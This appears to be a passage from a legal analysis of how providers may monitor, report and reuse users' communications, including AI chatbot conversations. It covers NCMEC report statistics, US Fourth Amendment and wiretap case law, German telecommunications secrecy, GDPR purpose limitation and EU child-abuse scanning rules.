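Reports with some connection to generative AI rose from 4,700 in 2023 to 67,000 in 2024 and 1.5 million in 2025. NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)* breaks down the 2025 total:

| Subject of the report | Approximate number |
|---|---|
| Material Amazon found while checking AI training data | 1.1 million |
| Material in training data, other reports | 12,000 |
| Users altering or engaging with an abuse file through AI, without a text prompt | 145,000 |
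| Users uploading a file and adding a prompt to try to make abuse images | 30,000 |
| Users making or possessing AI-generated abuse images | 7,000 |
| Other exploitation, such as in chats | 3,000 |
| Use of AI unclear | 133,000 |

Most of the 1.5 million reports therefore did not come from monitoring users. Amazon was checking material it had obtained from outside sources to train its models. Techdirt's *Six Months Of ‘AI CSAM Crisis’ Headlines Were Based On Misleading Data* points out that all 380,000 of Amazon's reports in the first half of 2025 were matches to known images and none involved images made by AI. Many readers had assumed the images were AI-made, partly because the reporting form has a box marked "Generative AI". Different companies use that box to mean different things, as Pfefferkorn explains in *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics*.

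About 185,000 reports, or one in eight, clearly concerned something a user did. Nearly all of these were about images and other files. Only about 3,000 were in the category that includes exploitation in chats, so the figures provide little evidence of how well companies can find abuse in ordinary text.

OpenAI made roughly 80 times as many reports in the first half of 2025 as in the same months of 2024, according to a Wired estimate cited by MediaPost. The increase could come from more abuse, more users or better detection, and the count alone doesn't show which.

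A large number of reports does not necessarily help the police. NCMEC could not act on any of Amazon's 1.1 million reports. Amazon told Engadget (*Amazon discovered a 'high volume' of CSAM in its AI training data*) that it had warned NCMEC of this in 2024, because it lacked the necessary details about data from third parties. NCMEC also lists Character Technologies, which runs the chatbot service Character.AI, and Elon Musk's xAI among the companies whose reports mostly lacked enough information to show where the offense took place. It says reports from Amazon and xAI improved in early 2026.

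### Why it matters who ordered the search

The Fourth Amendment restrains the government, so a company that searches its customers' files for its own reasons can give the police what it finds. In United States v. Jacobsen (1984), Federal Express employees opened a damaged package, saw white powder and called a federal drug agent. The Supreme Court held that the agent did not need a warrant to look at the powder, because he learned nothing the employees had not already discovered. Lawyers call this the private-search doctrine.

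However, the police may not search much further than the private party did without a warrant. In Walter v. United States (1980), the recipients of a misdirected package read the labels on some films, and federal agents then watched the films. The Supreme Court held that the agents needed a warrant to watch them.

If the government orders a company to search, the company may become the government's agent, in which case the doctrine no longer applies. Easterbrook considered this in *United States v. Blocker* (2026), a case about abuse images stored in a Dropbox account. Dropbox had promised to report such material to NCMEC, which in return supplied software to detect it. Blocker argued that this arrangement made Dropbox's search a government search.

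Easterbrook doubted it. Federal Express regularly tells the authorities about drugs in packages, and courts still treat its searches as private. Dropbox also had its own reason to keep abuse material off its service, since customers might leave if they knew it was there. Most importantly, the statute let Dropbox decide whether to search. He did not have to settle the question, because the court upheld the search on the ground that Blocker had consented.

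Subsection (f) therefore protects prosecutions as well as privacy. If Congress required companies to scan accounts, defendants could argue that every scan was a government search without a warrant, and no judge could issue individual warrants for millions of accounts. A law that ordered AI companies to read every conversation for signs of violence would face the same objection, and the evidence they found could be harder to use in court than evidence from a company that searched voluntarily.

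In *United States v. Ackerman* (2016), Neil Gorsuch, then an appeals judge, treated NCMEC itself as part of the government. AOL's software had matched only one of an email's attachments, but NCMEC opened the email and three other attachments as well. Newsom (2026), in *United States v. Brillhart*, quotes Gorsuch's explanation that this risked exposing private material AOL had never examined. Another appeals court has disagreed with him about NCMEC's status, and Easterbrook assumed without deciding that Gorsuch was right.

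### Matches that nobody has looked at

The problem is harder when a company reports a match without opening the customer's file. An employee has previously looked at what seems to be the same image, but in somebody else's account.

In *United States v. Wilson* (2021), the Ninth Circuit held that a police officer needed a warrant to open a defendant's email attachments, which nobody at Google or NCMEC had opened. The officer had opened them without one, then described them in detail to obtain warrants for the man's email and home. In *United States v. Maher* (2024), the Second Circuit reached the same conclusion about an image in a Gmail account.

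In *United States v. Lowers*, the Fourth Circuit held that a detective needed a warrant to open files that Google's software had matched but its employee had not opened (Thacker, 2026). The software had matched all 156 files in the defendant's account, and the employee had opened only 31 of them. The detective later opened at least three of the others. If she had opened only files the employee had already opened, she could have relied on Google's private search.

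The Fifth, Sixth and Eleventh Circuits take the opposite view. Newsom, writing for the Eleventh Circuit, argues that a hash differs from the label on a film because software computes it from the file's contents. He cites estimates that two different files have less than a one in a billion chance of sharing a hash. A computer is therefore less likely than a person to confuse two images, and an officer who opens the file learns nothing important that Google did not know.

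Newsom's argument about accuracy is strong for exact matches but weaker for Google's video tool, which can also match a modified copy or a video that mixes known abuse with other content. Pan noted that no court had applied the private-search doctrine to an inexact match and declined to be the first. In any case, requiring a warrant puts only a small burden on the police, since a match will usually give them enough evidence to get one. The requirement also does little to keep evidence out of court. Courts allowed the evidence in *Maher*, *Lowers* and *Johnson*, in the last two because of events between the first look and the later discoveries.

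Text typed to a chatbot would be harder still to fit within the doctrine. Software can't match a new threat to an earlier copy, so a classifier can only estimate that the words are dangerous. Newsom left open whether a private search requires a human. The police would have a weak basis for reading the man's conversation without a warrant if a classifier sent it to them before anyone at the company had read it. If a company reviewer had read it first, the police could argue that they were only repeating the reviewer's search. Human review may therefore catch the classifier's mistakes but also weaken the user's protection against warrantless police searches.

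### Whether the provider's terms end the user's privacy

The government can also argue that customers who agree to let a provider inspect their messages may no longer have any privacy for the Fourth Amendment to protect. This argument does not depend on what the company looked at.

Boggs rejected that argument in *Warshak*, and Thacker rejected it in 2026 when she considered Google's warning that it may analyze content to detect abuse. She accepted that the warning reduced the customer's expectation of privacy but denied that it left the police free to search. Techdirt's *2nd Circuit Appeals Court Says Gmail Terms Of Service Don’t Negate 4th* recounts that Google's terms did not excuse the lack of a warrant in *Maher* either.

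Judge Raymond Randolph took the opposite view in a separate opinion in *Johnson*. Google had told its customers that it would look for child abuse material and report it, so he thought Johnson could not reasonably expect privacy in such files. He distinguished the Supreme Court's ruling in *Chatrie*, reasoning that phones generate location data automatically, whereas Johnson chose to upload his files. But people also choose to write their emails, so this distinction, taken literally, would protect location records better than emails, which is hard to reconcile with *Warshak*.

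Easterbrook's argument in *Blocker*, written before *Chatrie*, is more careful because he did not claim that Dropbox's terms ended all privacy. A driver who lets a police officer open the trunk has consented to that search but still has privacy against neighbors and other officers. Similarly, Blocker had agreed that Dropbox could inspect his files and disclose them for five listed purposes, including preventing abuse and protecting people from serious injury. It did not matter to Easterbrook that few customers read such terms, or that the terms said Dropbox "may" look rather than that it would.

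The comparison's weakness is that the driver speaks to the police, while Blocker dealt only with a company and had to accept its terms or go without the service. The FBI got a warrant before it searched his account and computers, so the court did not have to decide whether his agreement with Dropbox would have let agents search everything themselves.

Easterbrook's approach also makes the wording of the terms very important, because consent covers only what the customer agreed to. If a provider promised to inspect messages only for threats of violence and to disclose nothing else, its customers would have a better argument that they had not consented to a report about their wages. But the provider could later change those terms, as Microsoft did with its privacy statement.

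## Lawsuits over reusing conversations for the provider's own purposes

An email company has to handle its customers' messages to deliver them. Since 2010, people have been suing over whether the company is eavesdropping when it also uses the contents for its own purposes, such as choosing advertisements. AI companies whose software answers telephone calls or chats directly with users now face the same question. Most of the important rulings come from federal trial judges in Northern California, who have disagreed and are not bound by one another's decisions.

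### Reading email to sell advertising

Google began scanning Gmail messages to choose advertisements when it launched the service in 2004, according to Privacy International's *Google ceases scanning email for ad targeting*. The first of seven lawsuits over the practice began in Texas in November 2010, and all seven eventually came before Judge Lucy Koh in San Jose. She issued her main ruling, *In re Google Inc. Gmail Litigation* (2013), in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California.

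The plaintiffs said Google intercepted emails in transit to target advertisements and to build profiles of users. Some had Gmail accounts. Others used email that Google ran for their university or internet provider. They generally saw no advertisements based on their mail, but said Google profiled them anyway. A third group had never had a Google account and had only exchanged emails with people who had one.

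Google relied on a part of the wiretap act separate from the provider exception. The act forbids interception only with a "device", which it defines to exclude equipment that a communications provider uses "in the ordinary course of its business". Google argued that scanning for advertising was an ordinary part of its business.

Koh refused to dismiss the wiretap claims. She held that the exception covers an interception only if it helps to transmit the message or is incidental to doing so. She reasoned that the word "ordinary" had to exclude some of what a company does for profit. She also drew on cases about employers who listened to their staff's calls. In one, an employer could listen long enough to learn that a call was personal but then had to stop, even though the employee was talking about a job interview.

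The plaintiffs alleged that Google's spam filter, virus scanner and spell checker ran separately from the equipment that scanned emails for advertising purposes. If so, Google could have turned off the advertising scan and still delivered the mail. Koh had to assume at this stage that the allegations were true, so she did not decide whether Google had broken the law.

She also cited the service-observing proviso, arguing that Congress would have had no reason to limit random monitoring to quality checks if providers could already intercept messages for any business purpose. She mistakenly wrote that the proviso applied to email companies, and corrected this three years later after Google pointed it out. The mistake only slightly weakened her argument, because the ordinary-course exception also covers telephone companies, and on Google's reading they could have ignored the proviso.

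### Consent to one use

Google also argued that users had agreed to the scanning. Its 2007 terms reserved the right to "pre-screen, review, flag, filter" and remove content, but Koh read this as consent only to screening for objectionable material. Under another clause, advertisements "may" be targeted to stored information. She thought this showed only that Google was able to scan, not that it would, and the clause did not mention messages in transit.

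Consent of this kind restricts how a provider may use conversations, because agreeing to one use does not permit another. Koh's view is hard to reconcile with Easterbrook's in *Blocker*. He thought it did not matter that Dropbox's terms said only that it "may" look. Easterbrook was applying the Fourth Amendment and Koh the wiretap act, but both had to decide what a customer accepts by agreeing to terms like these.

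However, a company can remove this restriction by clearly describing the additional use in its terms. The people without Google accounts had a stronger case because they had not accepted any terms. Google argued that everyone who sends email knows that computers process it. Koh replied that senders accept that a recipient may keep or forward their messages, which is different from letting the company that carries the messages exploit them.

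The question of consent also ended the case. In March 2014, Koh refused to let the plaintiffs sue as a class, because the court would have had to determine person by person who had known about the scanning and agreed to it. By July, the individual plaintiffs had dropped their claims. Koh had read the law in their favor, but one person's claim is rarely worth the cost of suing Google.

### A broader reading of the exception

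About ten weeks after Koh's ruling, Paul Grewal, a magistrate judge on the same court, sided with Google on the ordinary-course exception in *In re Google, Inc. Privacy Policy Litigation* (2013). Google had once promised to ask for consent before using personal information for a purpose other than the one it was collected for. In March 2012, it replaced most of its privacy policies with a single policy that let it combine information about a user from Gmail, YouTube, search and other products.

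Grewal thought Congress had chosen the word "business" to cover more than delivering messages, and that targeted advertising was plainly Google's business. His best argument was that it is hard to say what an email service needs. Filtering spam and indexing old messages do not transmit anything either, but the plaintiffs did not object to those. Koh answered that some such features might be instrumental to the service and that Google could ask for consent to the rest. That is workable, but it leaves unclear which features require consent.

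Both judges relied on the same two appeals court decisions. In *Hall v. Earthlink*, an internet company kept receiving emails for an account it had closed. Grewal thought receiving them was unnecessary to providing email, but the company could not return the messages to their senders, which supports Koh's view that receiving them was incidental to the service. In *Kirch v. Embarq*, an internet provider let an advertising company called NebuAd extract data from its customers' traffic. The provider won because it saw only what it would have seen anyway. NebuAd, which used the data, is the closer comparison to Google, but it had settled and the court did not rule on its conduct.

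Grewal also distinguished Koh's case because the plaintiffs there had accused Google of violating its own policies. The plaintiffs in his case argued that the new policy contradicted Google's earlier promises, but he answered that Google had announced the change publicly. By that reasoning, a company can escape its own restriction on use by announcing that the restriction has ended.

In 2014, Judge Phyllis Hamilton agreed with Koh in a case about Facebook's scanning of private messages. She wrote that a provider cannot adopt "any revenue-generating practice" and call it ordinary by its own standard. This is the most persuasive objection to Grewal's reading, because under that reading the companies with the most intrusive practices would get the widest exemption.

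Koh returned to the question in *Matera v. Google Inc.* (2016), a suit by a man who had never had a Gmail account. He alleged that Google used systems called Content Onebox and Changeling to read emails in transit, and another called Nemo to work out how to make money from the results. Google now argued that advertising paid for Gmail, so reading emails for advertising helped to provide the service.

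Koh pointed out that Google had stopped scanning emails for advertising in its service for schools in April 2014 and still provided the schools with email. This strongly suggests that the scanning had no technical role in delivering email. It does not fully answer the argument about money, since advertising to everyone else might have paid for the schools' service. But Google soon showed that it could pay for email with advertisements without reading the emails to choose which ones to show.

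### How the scanning ended

Under a first proposed settlement, described in EPIC's *Google Settles Wiretapping Suit, Shifts Scanning of Gmail Messages to Servers* (2016), Google could have scanned emails for advertising on its servers, but only once users could retrieve them. The change would have made almost no difference to users, but it mattered a great deal legally because the Wiretap Act protects messages in transit, while the Stored Communications Act lets a provider read what it stores.

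Koh rejected the settlement in March 2017. Fortune (2017) quotes her complaint that the notice to the public was "difficult to understand" and did not clearly disclose what Google did with emails from people outside Gmail. The terms would also have let Google scan a message in transit for spam and malware and then use the results for advertising. According to eWeek, Koh said the lawyers had given her no legal authority showing that scanning with a "dual purpose" would comply with the law.

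In June 2017, Google announced that it would stop using or scanning consumer Gmail for personalized advertising later that year (Greene, 2017, *As G Suite gains traction in the enterprise*). It continued to scan email to detect spam and phishing and to suggest replies. Google was trying to attract business customers. It did not use their email for advertising, but many of them were confused about this. The lawsuit may also have influenced the decision, but Google had a commercial reason to stop even if it expected to win the case.

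Koh approved a second settlement in February 2018. MLex's *Judge grants final approval to second settlement in Gmail privacy case* (2018) reports that the settlement barred Google from processing emails for advertising before delivery and restricted how it could use information from other automated scanning at that stage. The limit on use closed the gap in the first version. But the restrictions lasted only three years, according to MediaPost's *Google's Settlement Over Gmail Scans Moves Forward*. Users received no money, and the lawyers could receive up to $2.2 million. Since the order expired, the main protection has been Google's own commitment. The Gmail cases never produced an appeals court ruling on the exception.

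### Software that listens to customer-service calls

Misael Ambriz sued Google under section 631 of the California Invasion of Privacy Act, which forbids tapping a line, reading a message in transit without everyone's consent, and using information obtained in either way. Ambriz had called Verizon's customer service several times, and Verizon used Google's Cloud Contact Center AI. With this software, a "virtual agent" talks to the caller first. If the call goes to an employee, the software keeps transcribing the conversation and suggests what the employee should say.

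Only an outsider can eavesdrop under section 631, so the case depended on whether Google was an outsider or part of Verizon's end of the call. In June 2024, Judge Rita Lin dismissed the first complaint in *Ambriz v. Google, LLC* without deciding that question. She ruled that Google had acted as the agent of a telephone company, and the California law exempts telephone companies' own services. Koh had refused to extend that exemption to Gmail. Ambriz then amended the complaint, and the case grew to include calls to companies such as Hulu, GoDaddy and Home Depot.

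On February 10, 2025, Lin let the new complaint proceed. She had to choose between two tests that judges had used for software vendors, both explained in National Law Review's *Extension Vs. Capability* (2025). Under the extension test, a vendor that only records a conversation and stores it for its client is like the client's tape recorder. Under the capability test, the vendor is an outsider if it is capable of using the conversation for its own benefit, whether or not it does.

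Lin chose the capability test. One reason, according to ZwillGen's *Federal Judge Allows Google Customer Service AI Class Action to Proceed* (2025), was that section 631 already has a separate clause about using overheard conversations. That clause would add little if a vendor counted as an eavesdropper only if it used the conversation.

A practical argument for her choice is also that a caller cannot see what Google does with a recording, and Google holds the evidence of any later use. The best argument for the extension test is that nearly any company that processes readable text can copy it. Taken literally, the capability test could therefore treat every ordinary vendor of call-recording software as an eavesdropper, even one that has never used a recording for its own purposes. A caller who is content for Verizon to keep a recording loses little if Google merely stores it for Verizon.

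### Why a vendor would want to tie its own hands

Google's terms allowed it to use customers' data to improve its AI models if the client gave permission. Google argued that its contracts prohibited such use without that permission. Lin was not persuaded, and found that the callers had adequately alleged that Google was able to use their calls to improve its models (Top Class Actions, 2025).

The capability test therefore gives a vendor a financial reason to accept a restriction that it cannot easily lift. California law has allowed $5,000 in damages per violation, which could add up to a very large sum for software that handles millions of calls. An unconditional ban on training, with no client waiver, would be better evidence than Google's terms were that the vendor cannot use the conversations for its own purposes. But Lin thought that a contractual ban did not remove the ability to use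 them, so even that might not be enough. A vendor would be safer if it deleted each conversation immediately or encrypted the stored copies with a key that only the client held.

This would favor technical design over policy, much as Google's change to its location data did. But a vendor that can't read past calls to train on them also can't investigate abuse in them. Judges could reduce this conflict by asking whether the vendor can use conversations for its own benefit, and not counting a security check it carries out for the client as such a use.

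Judge Susan Illston adopted the capability test in August 2025 in Taylor v. ConverseNow (Duane Morris, *Northern District of California Allows CIPA Claims Against AI Pizza Ordering Assistant*, 2025). The plaintiff had phoned a Domino's restaurant and given her name, address and card number to ConverseNow's AI system, thinking it was an employee. She also accused the company of using the recordings to improve its products (Wilson Sonsini, 2025). The case is therefore weak support for the view that capability alone is enough, because she might have won this round under the extension test too.

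Other companies have avoided liability on grounds unrelated to either test. In 2026, a federal judge ruled for Papa John's and its call-center company without a trial, in a decision that might narrow the law, according to California Courts Newsroom's *Novel Privacy Ruling Could Narrow Scope of 'Wiretapping' Statute* (2026). The defense depended on the kind of telephone equipment at the call center. Loeb & Loeb (2026) therefore advise companies to audit their equipment early in a lawsuit. This distinction is arbitrary for callers, because the equipment does not affect what happens to the recording.

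In August 2026, the plaintiffs in what appears to be the Ambriz case argued that Google could not rely on consent that callers had given to its clients (MLex's *Google must face amended US claims in wiretap case, plaintiffs say* (2026)). On September 10, Google filed its final brief asking the judge to dismiss the third amended complaint (MLex's *Google files reply in support of dismissing US wiretap case* (2026)). After almost three years, the parties were still arguing about whether the complaint stated a valid claim rather than what Google had done with the calls.

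California also changed its law in 2026, when the governor signed a bill that stops private lawsuits under one provision of the Invasion of Privacy Act and asked the legislature to extend the ban to more claims about website tracking (Law360's *Calif. Gov. Pushes For More In Signing Bill Limiting CIPA Suits*). Ortiz (2026), in *How Silicon Valley used Main Street's outrage against California privacy law*, reports that supporters promoted the change as relief for small businesses but that it also protects large technology companies. Plaintiffs can still sue in other ways. In October, Bleicher and Landis (2026), in *The Call is Coming from Inside the AI as Wiretap Claims Multiply*, described continuing suits over voice agents, meeting notetakers and built-in assistants.

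### Talking to the chatbot directly

When someone uses an AI company's own chatbot, the company has a good argument that it is a party to the conversation. If it is, it cannot violate section 631 by monitoring the conversation, and the federal Wiretap Act generally does not stop it from reusing the contents.

The capability test only identifies outsiders, so it does not help the user here. If the man with the lost deposit used a chatbot on his landlord's website, the AI vendor behind it might be an eavesdropper merely because it could train on his words. Oddly, the same vendor probably would not be one if he used its own site, even if it did train on them. The justification is that he chose to deal with the vendor and could have read its terms.

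The user's best argument against this is that he was writing to a program to get an answer, not to the company's advertising department. In the Gmail case, Koh gave weight to the claim that the advertising scan used separate equipment for a separate purpose. A lawyer could make the same argument about a system that copies prompts for advertising before the chatbot replies. But the emails Google scanned were not addressed to Google, and the law normally treats a company's departments as one party. Under the current statutes, the provider has the better argument.

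If a company secretly sold conversations it had promised to keep private, a user could try to invoke the federal act's exception for recordings made to commit a crime or civil wrong. Breach of contract alone would probably not be enough, since the exception concerns wrongs such as fraud or invasion of privacy. California's section 632 is stricter in that it requires everyone's consent to record a confidential conversation. That could matter for spoken chats, but a person who types into a chatbot and sees the text stay on the screen can hardly claim that the recording was secret.

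If a court treated the provider as an outsider after all, the Gmail rulings would matter again. Under Koh's reading, the company could defend abuse review as part of running the service, but would have trouble defending advertising. Training is harder to classify because it improves later answers but isn't needed for the present one. AI companies that serve business customers without training on their conversations have created evidence that the service can run without training, much as Google did with advertising when it served schools. Under Grewal's reading, all three uses would probably be ordinary business.

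Consent may make these questions unnecessary. Under federal law, one party's consent is enough, and every user accepts the provider's terms. By Koh's standard, those terms would permit training only if they clearly mention it, so terms that mention only abuse review would not be enough. The provider's position is weaker against people who never accepted its terms. Ruehr's *10 Ways To Avoid Privacy Risks Revealed In AI Notetaker Suits* describes claims that Otter.ai trained its transcription tool on users' conversations and that Granola's notetaker joined video calls without participants knowing. A friend whose old email a user pastes into a chatbot has a weaker complaint, because the email had already arrived and its recipient was free to show it to others.

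### Whether the Stored Communications Act covers the chats

Courts have not settled whether the Stored Communications Act protects conversations with a chatbot. The act covers services that let people send and receive messages, and "remote computing" services, which store or process data for the public. Chatbots fit the second category more naturally. When Congress wrote the act in 1986, businesses sent their records to outside companies with large computers and received the results. A chatbot user likewise sends text to a distant computer for processing. This supports Pell and Salgado's view that the act can protect a prompt even if no other person receives it.

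One strong objection is that, as with files in online storage, an account might lose the act's protection if its terms allow training or advertising, so a business account without training could have protection that a free account lacks. Another strong objection is that the act lets the recipient of a message consent to its disclosure. If the AI company is the recipient, it could consent itself, and the ban on disclosure would barely restrict it.

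Supporters of coverage can answer that the company processes the man's text on his instructions, and is no more the recipient of that text than a payroll company is the recipient of the payroll it calculates. This reading fits the purpose of the act better, but it does not solve the problem of terms that permit other uses, which only Congress could fix cleanly.

Even if the act applied, it would restrict disclosure, not the company's own reuse. The plaintiffs in Grewal's case argued that Google violated the act by combining their information without consent. Grewal wrote that this claim "borders on frivolous", because the act exempts access that the provider authorizes. The act also forbids only knowing disclosure, which weakens a user's possible argument that training discloses a conversation if the model later repeats part of it to a stranger. A company would rarely know in advance which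 sentences its model would repeat.

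## German telecommunications secrecy and European purpose limitation

The Stored Communications Act restricts disclosure of stored messages but leaves providers largely free to reuse them. German telecommunications law restricts both disclosure and reuse. Under section 3 of the TDDDG, Germany's statute on privacy in telecommunications and digital services, a provider may learn only what it needs to run and protect its service, and may use that knowledge only for those purposes. However, the section almost certainly does not cover conversations with a chatbot. For those, the main European limit is purpose limitation under the GDPR, the European Union's general data protection law. It bars companies from reusing data for a purpose incompatible with the one they collected it for.

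### What a German provider may know and use

*Confidentiality of Communications*, an unofficial English translation from the Dresden data protection firm DATUREX, gives the wording of section 3 as of January 9, 2026. Paragraph 1 makes both the content of a communication and its circumstances secret, including who took part and whether an attempt to connect failed. If the man with the lost deposit called his landlord and nobody answered, his telephone company could not reveal that he had tried.

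Paragraph 2 binds companies that offer telecommunications services to the public or commercially, operators of the networks and equipment, and anyone who helps provide the services. The duty of secrecy continues after the work ends, so an engineer who resigns still may not sell what he has read.

Paragraph 3 bars a provider from obtaining knowledge of communications "beyond what is necessary" to provide its services or operate its network, which includes protecting its technical systems. The provider may use what it learns only for those purposes. Any other use, including disclosure, needs a statute that permits it and "expressly refers to telecommunications processes". The duty to report certain planned crimes, under section 138 of the Criminal Code, takes precedence over these restrictions.

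An engineer repairing a customer's mailbox at a German email company may read a message in it if the repair requires it. If the customer says in that message that he does not declare part of his wages, the engineer may not tell the tax office. A statute that lets the tax office question companies in general would not change this, because a statute permitting the disclosure must mention telecommunications. The American exception for crimes found inadvertently has no such requirement, and the service-observing proviso does not restrict use.

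"Technical systems" is also narrower than the "rights or property" that American providers may protect. The term clearly covers filtering spam and malware. Microsoft's search of a blogger's mailbox for stolen software would have been much harder to defend, because the theft did not endanger the email service.

The requirement of an express reference means that lawmakers must vote openly on each new use, though exceptions can still accumulate. One example is the German Bundestag's *Gesetz zur Umsetzung der Richtlinie (EU) 2023/1544* (March 10, 2026), a law on electronic evidence. While it was still a bill, a committee report to the parliament described a plan to amend the TDDDG to let providers process data under European orders to preserve or produce evidence.

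### The duty to report planned crimes

Section 138 makes it a crime to stay silent after credibly learning of certain planned crimes while there is still time to prevent them. The list includes murder, manslaughter, robbery and arson, but not ordinary assault or tax evasion. The person who knows can tell either the authorities or the intended victim, whereas the American emergency exception does not cover telling the victim.

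An engineer who read a credible plan to kill the landlord would therefore have to report it, and could do so by telephoning the landlord. If the plan was to punch the landlord, section 138 would not apply, and the engineer would need some other justification for breaking secrecy. A remark that the landlord "will be sorry" is probably too vague to count as credible knowledge of either plan. Section 138 does not require anyone to search for such plans.

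Under section 206 of the German Criminal Code, an employee of a telecommunications company who, without authority, discloses a fact protected by telecommunications secrecy faces up to five years in prison. In the best-known case, Deutsche Telekom's security staff had the company's call records searched in 2005 and 2006 for contacts between journalists and members of its supervisory board, to find out who was leaking. In 2010, a court in Bonn sentenced a former security manager to three and a half years in prison, partly for breaching telecommunications secrecy. The law can therefore be enforced when a company misuses its own records, but the public learned of this misuse only in 2008, two years after it ended.

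The federal data protection commissioner is responsible for routine supervision, and a bill before the Bundestag in 2021 gave the commissioner the power to fine companies. In 2025 the commissioner fined Vodafone €45 million for poor control of its sales partners and weak login security. The fine is evidence that the regulator is active, but not that it checks how companies use what they learn from customers' communications.

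### Why a chatbot falls outside telecommunications secrecy

In July 2025, the Bundesnetzagentur, Germany's telecommunications regulator, revised its guidance on which online services count as interpersonal telecommunications. Under this guidance, there must generally be a natural person at each end. A company can be a party if a person acts for it, as when a customer writes to a company's mailbox. Communication between a person and a machine does not count, and the guidance gives chatbots, including those that use AI, as an example.

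The same guidance links the TDDDG's data protection duties to telecommunications services. If a chatbot is not such a service, section 3 does not bind the company that runs it. A court could reject this regulator's reading, but the exclusion comes from European law. BEREC, the body of European telecommunications regulators, also reads the European definition as excluding communication with machines.

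The German rule depends only on whether the conversation includes a second person, so it avoids the American question of whether a chatbot company is a carrier or a party to the conversation. It strongly protects a man's email to a friend about his landlord but does not protect the same words typed to a chatbot. The Munich appeals court's ruling *E-Mail-Hosting-Dienst kein Anbieter eines digitalen Dienstes im Sinne des TDDDG* (OLG München, 2025) confirms that hosting email is a communications service.

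An AI company could still come partly under section 3. If its app let users write to one another, the rules would apply to that function, unless it was a minor feature that users could not separate from the main product. The statute would also cover an American company with no office in Germany if it provided services there, according to DATUREX's translation of the opening section.

### Chats kept for abuse review and wanted for training

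The GDPR does cover chatbots, because a conversation linked to an account is personal data. Article 5(1)(b) lets a company collect such data only for "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes" and forbids later processing that is incompatible with them. Unlike section 3, this rule has no fixed list of purposes, so the company chooses its own.

Purpose limitation does little to stop a company from using chats for both abuse review and training if it tells users about both uses from the start. The company still needs a legal basis for each use, such as consent or a legitimate interest that the user's interests do not outweigh. Purpose limitation matters more when the company later decides on a new use, because Article 6(4) then requires it to weigh at least five factors, unless the user consents or a suitable law allows the new use.

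Suppose the company promised to keep flagged chats only for abuse review. A year later, its engineers want to train on the conversation about the landlord. They might use it for the next chatbot, or for the classifier that flagged it:

| Factor in Article 6(4) | Training the next chatbot | Training the classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Link between the old and new purposes | Weak, since better answers do not detect abuse | Strong, since the classifier carries out abuse review |
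| Context in which the company collected the data | The man expected a safety check at most | He might expect the company to correct its safety checks |
| Nature of the data | A dispute, undeclared wages and a possible threat | The same |
| Consequences for the user | The chatbot might repeat a passage to a stranger | The classifier produces labels, but might flag him again |
| Safeguards | Removing names helps, though the details may still identify him | The same, and few employees need access |

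Training the chatbot probably fails this test, while training the classifier probably passes if the company removes identifying details and deletes the copies afterwards. Using the same chat to sell advertising would be harder to justify than either.

The European Union's highest court applied these factors in 2022 to Digi, a Hungarian internet and television company. After a technical fault, Digi copied the data of about a third of its private customers into a test database. The court thought testing and correcting errors could be compatible with the original purpose, because customers need a service that works. But Digi kept the copy after it finished the tests, and the court held that the GDPR forbids this. The ruling supports using data to repair an existing safety system more than using it to build a new product.

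A company might also argue that training is scientific research, which Article 5(1)(b) treats as compatible with the original purpose if there are safeguards. This argument is plausible for a published study of how people misuse chatbots, but weak for developing a commercial model.

Even if the new use is compatible, Article 13 requires the company to tell users before that use begins. Telling them does not make an incompatible use lawful, though it might have under Judge Grewal's reasoning in the Google privacy case. The company is the first to apply the European test, does so in private, and has an interest in finding the new use compatible, which weakens the test.

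### The Italian case against OpenAI

The best-known decision on AI chat data came from the Garante, Italy's data protection authority. On March 20, 2023, a fault in OpenAI's ChatGPT let some users see the titles of other people's active conversations. The Garante temporarily banned the service and began an investigation. In November 2024, it fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered the company to run a six-month publicity campaign in the Italian media.

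The main finding of the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, was that OpenAI had trained ChatGPT on users' personal data without first identifying an adequate legal basis, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With First AI GDPR Fine by Italian Privacy Body* (2024). The Garante also found that the company had not been transparent with users. ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026) reports that the Garante also accused OpenAI of failing to notify it of the March 2023 breach.

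On March 18, 2026, the Court of Rome annulled the whole order, including the publicity campaign. The court ruled on jurisdiction and did not examine whether OpenAI had broken the law. Under the GDPR, the authority in the country of a company's main European establishment normally leads cross-border cases. OpenAI had no establishment in the European Union when the investigation began, but in February 2024, before the Garante reached its decision, it made an Irish subsidiary responsible for its European users. According to PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed*, the court's full reasoning became available only on May 28.

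The law firm ADVANT Nctm considers the ruling, in practical effect, a defeat on the merits for the regulator. That seems right, since the regulator's three years of work produced no penalty. The ruling still does not vindicate OpenAI's conduct. A commentary for the Cross-Border Data Forum questioned the size of the fine but found the underlying violations "difficult to contest on the merits".

In January 2025, the Garante also ordered the Chinese company DeepSeek to stop processing Italian users' data. That spring it fined the maker of Replika, a companion chatbot, €5 million, partly for lacking a legal basis to process users' data. These cases show that a regulator can act quickly against a company with no European base. They provide less evidence about purpose limitation, because the OpenAI and Replika decisions concerned whether the companies had any legal basis. The Garante therefore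 did not have to decide whether a company may train models on chats it had reviewed for abuse.

### Scanning private messages for child abuse

European law has a much tighter use restriction for messaging and webmail. Since December 2020, these services have come under the ePrivacy Directive, which protects the confidentiality of communications. A temporary regulation lifts that protection for companies that choose to look for child sexual abuse. The regulation's text is in the Council of the EU's *Outcome of the European Parliament's second reading* (2026).

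The companies may scan for the "sole purpose" of finding and reporting abuse and removing abuse material. If they find a suspected case, they may store the data only to:

- report it to the authorities or a child protection organization;
- block the user's account or suspend the service;
- create a hash of confirmed abuse material;
- let the user challenge the decision;
- answer lawful requests from police or courts about child sexual abuse offences.

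Companies must delete the data when they no longer need them for the listed purposes, and after 12 months at the latest. A reviewer who opened a suspicious message that also mentioned undeclared wages could do nothing with the information about the wages. The list does not include training, so a company is apparently not allowed to keep real grooming conversations to improve its classifier, although it may make hashes from images.

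Scanning is voluntary, but a company that scans must report every "reasoned and verified suspicion" without delay. An employee must first confirm suspected grooming and previously unknown images, but not matches with known images. Scanners may not process audio, and those that process text must be "not able to deduce the substance of the content". That condition suits software that looks for telltale patterns, but a modern language model seems unlikely to meet it, because such a model detects grooming by interpreting what people write.

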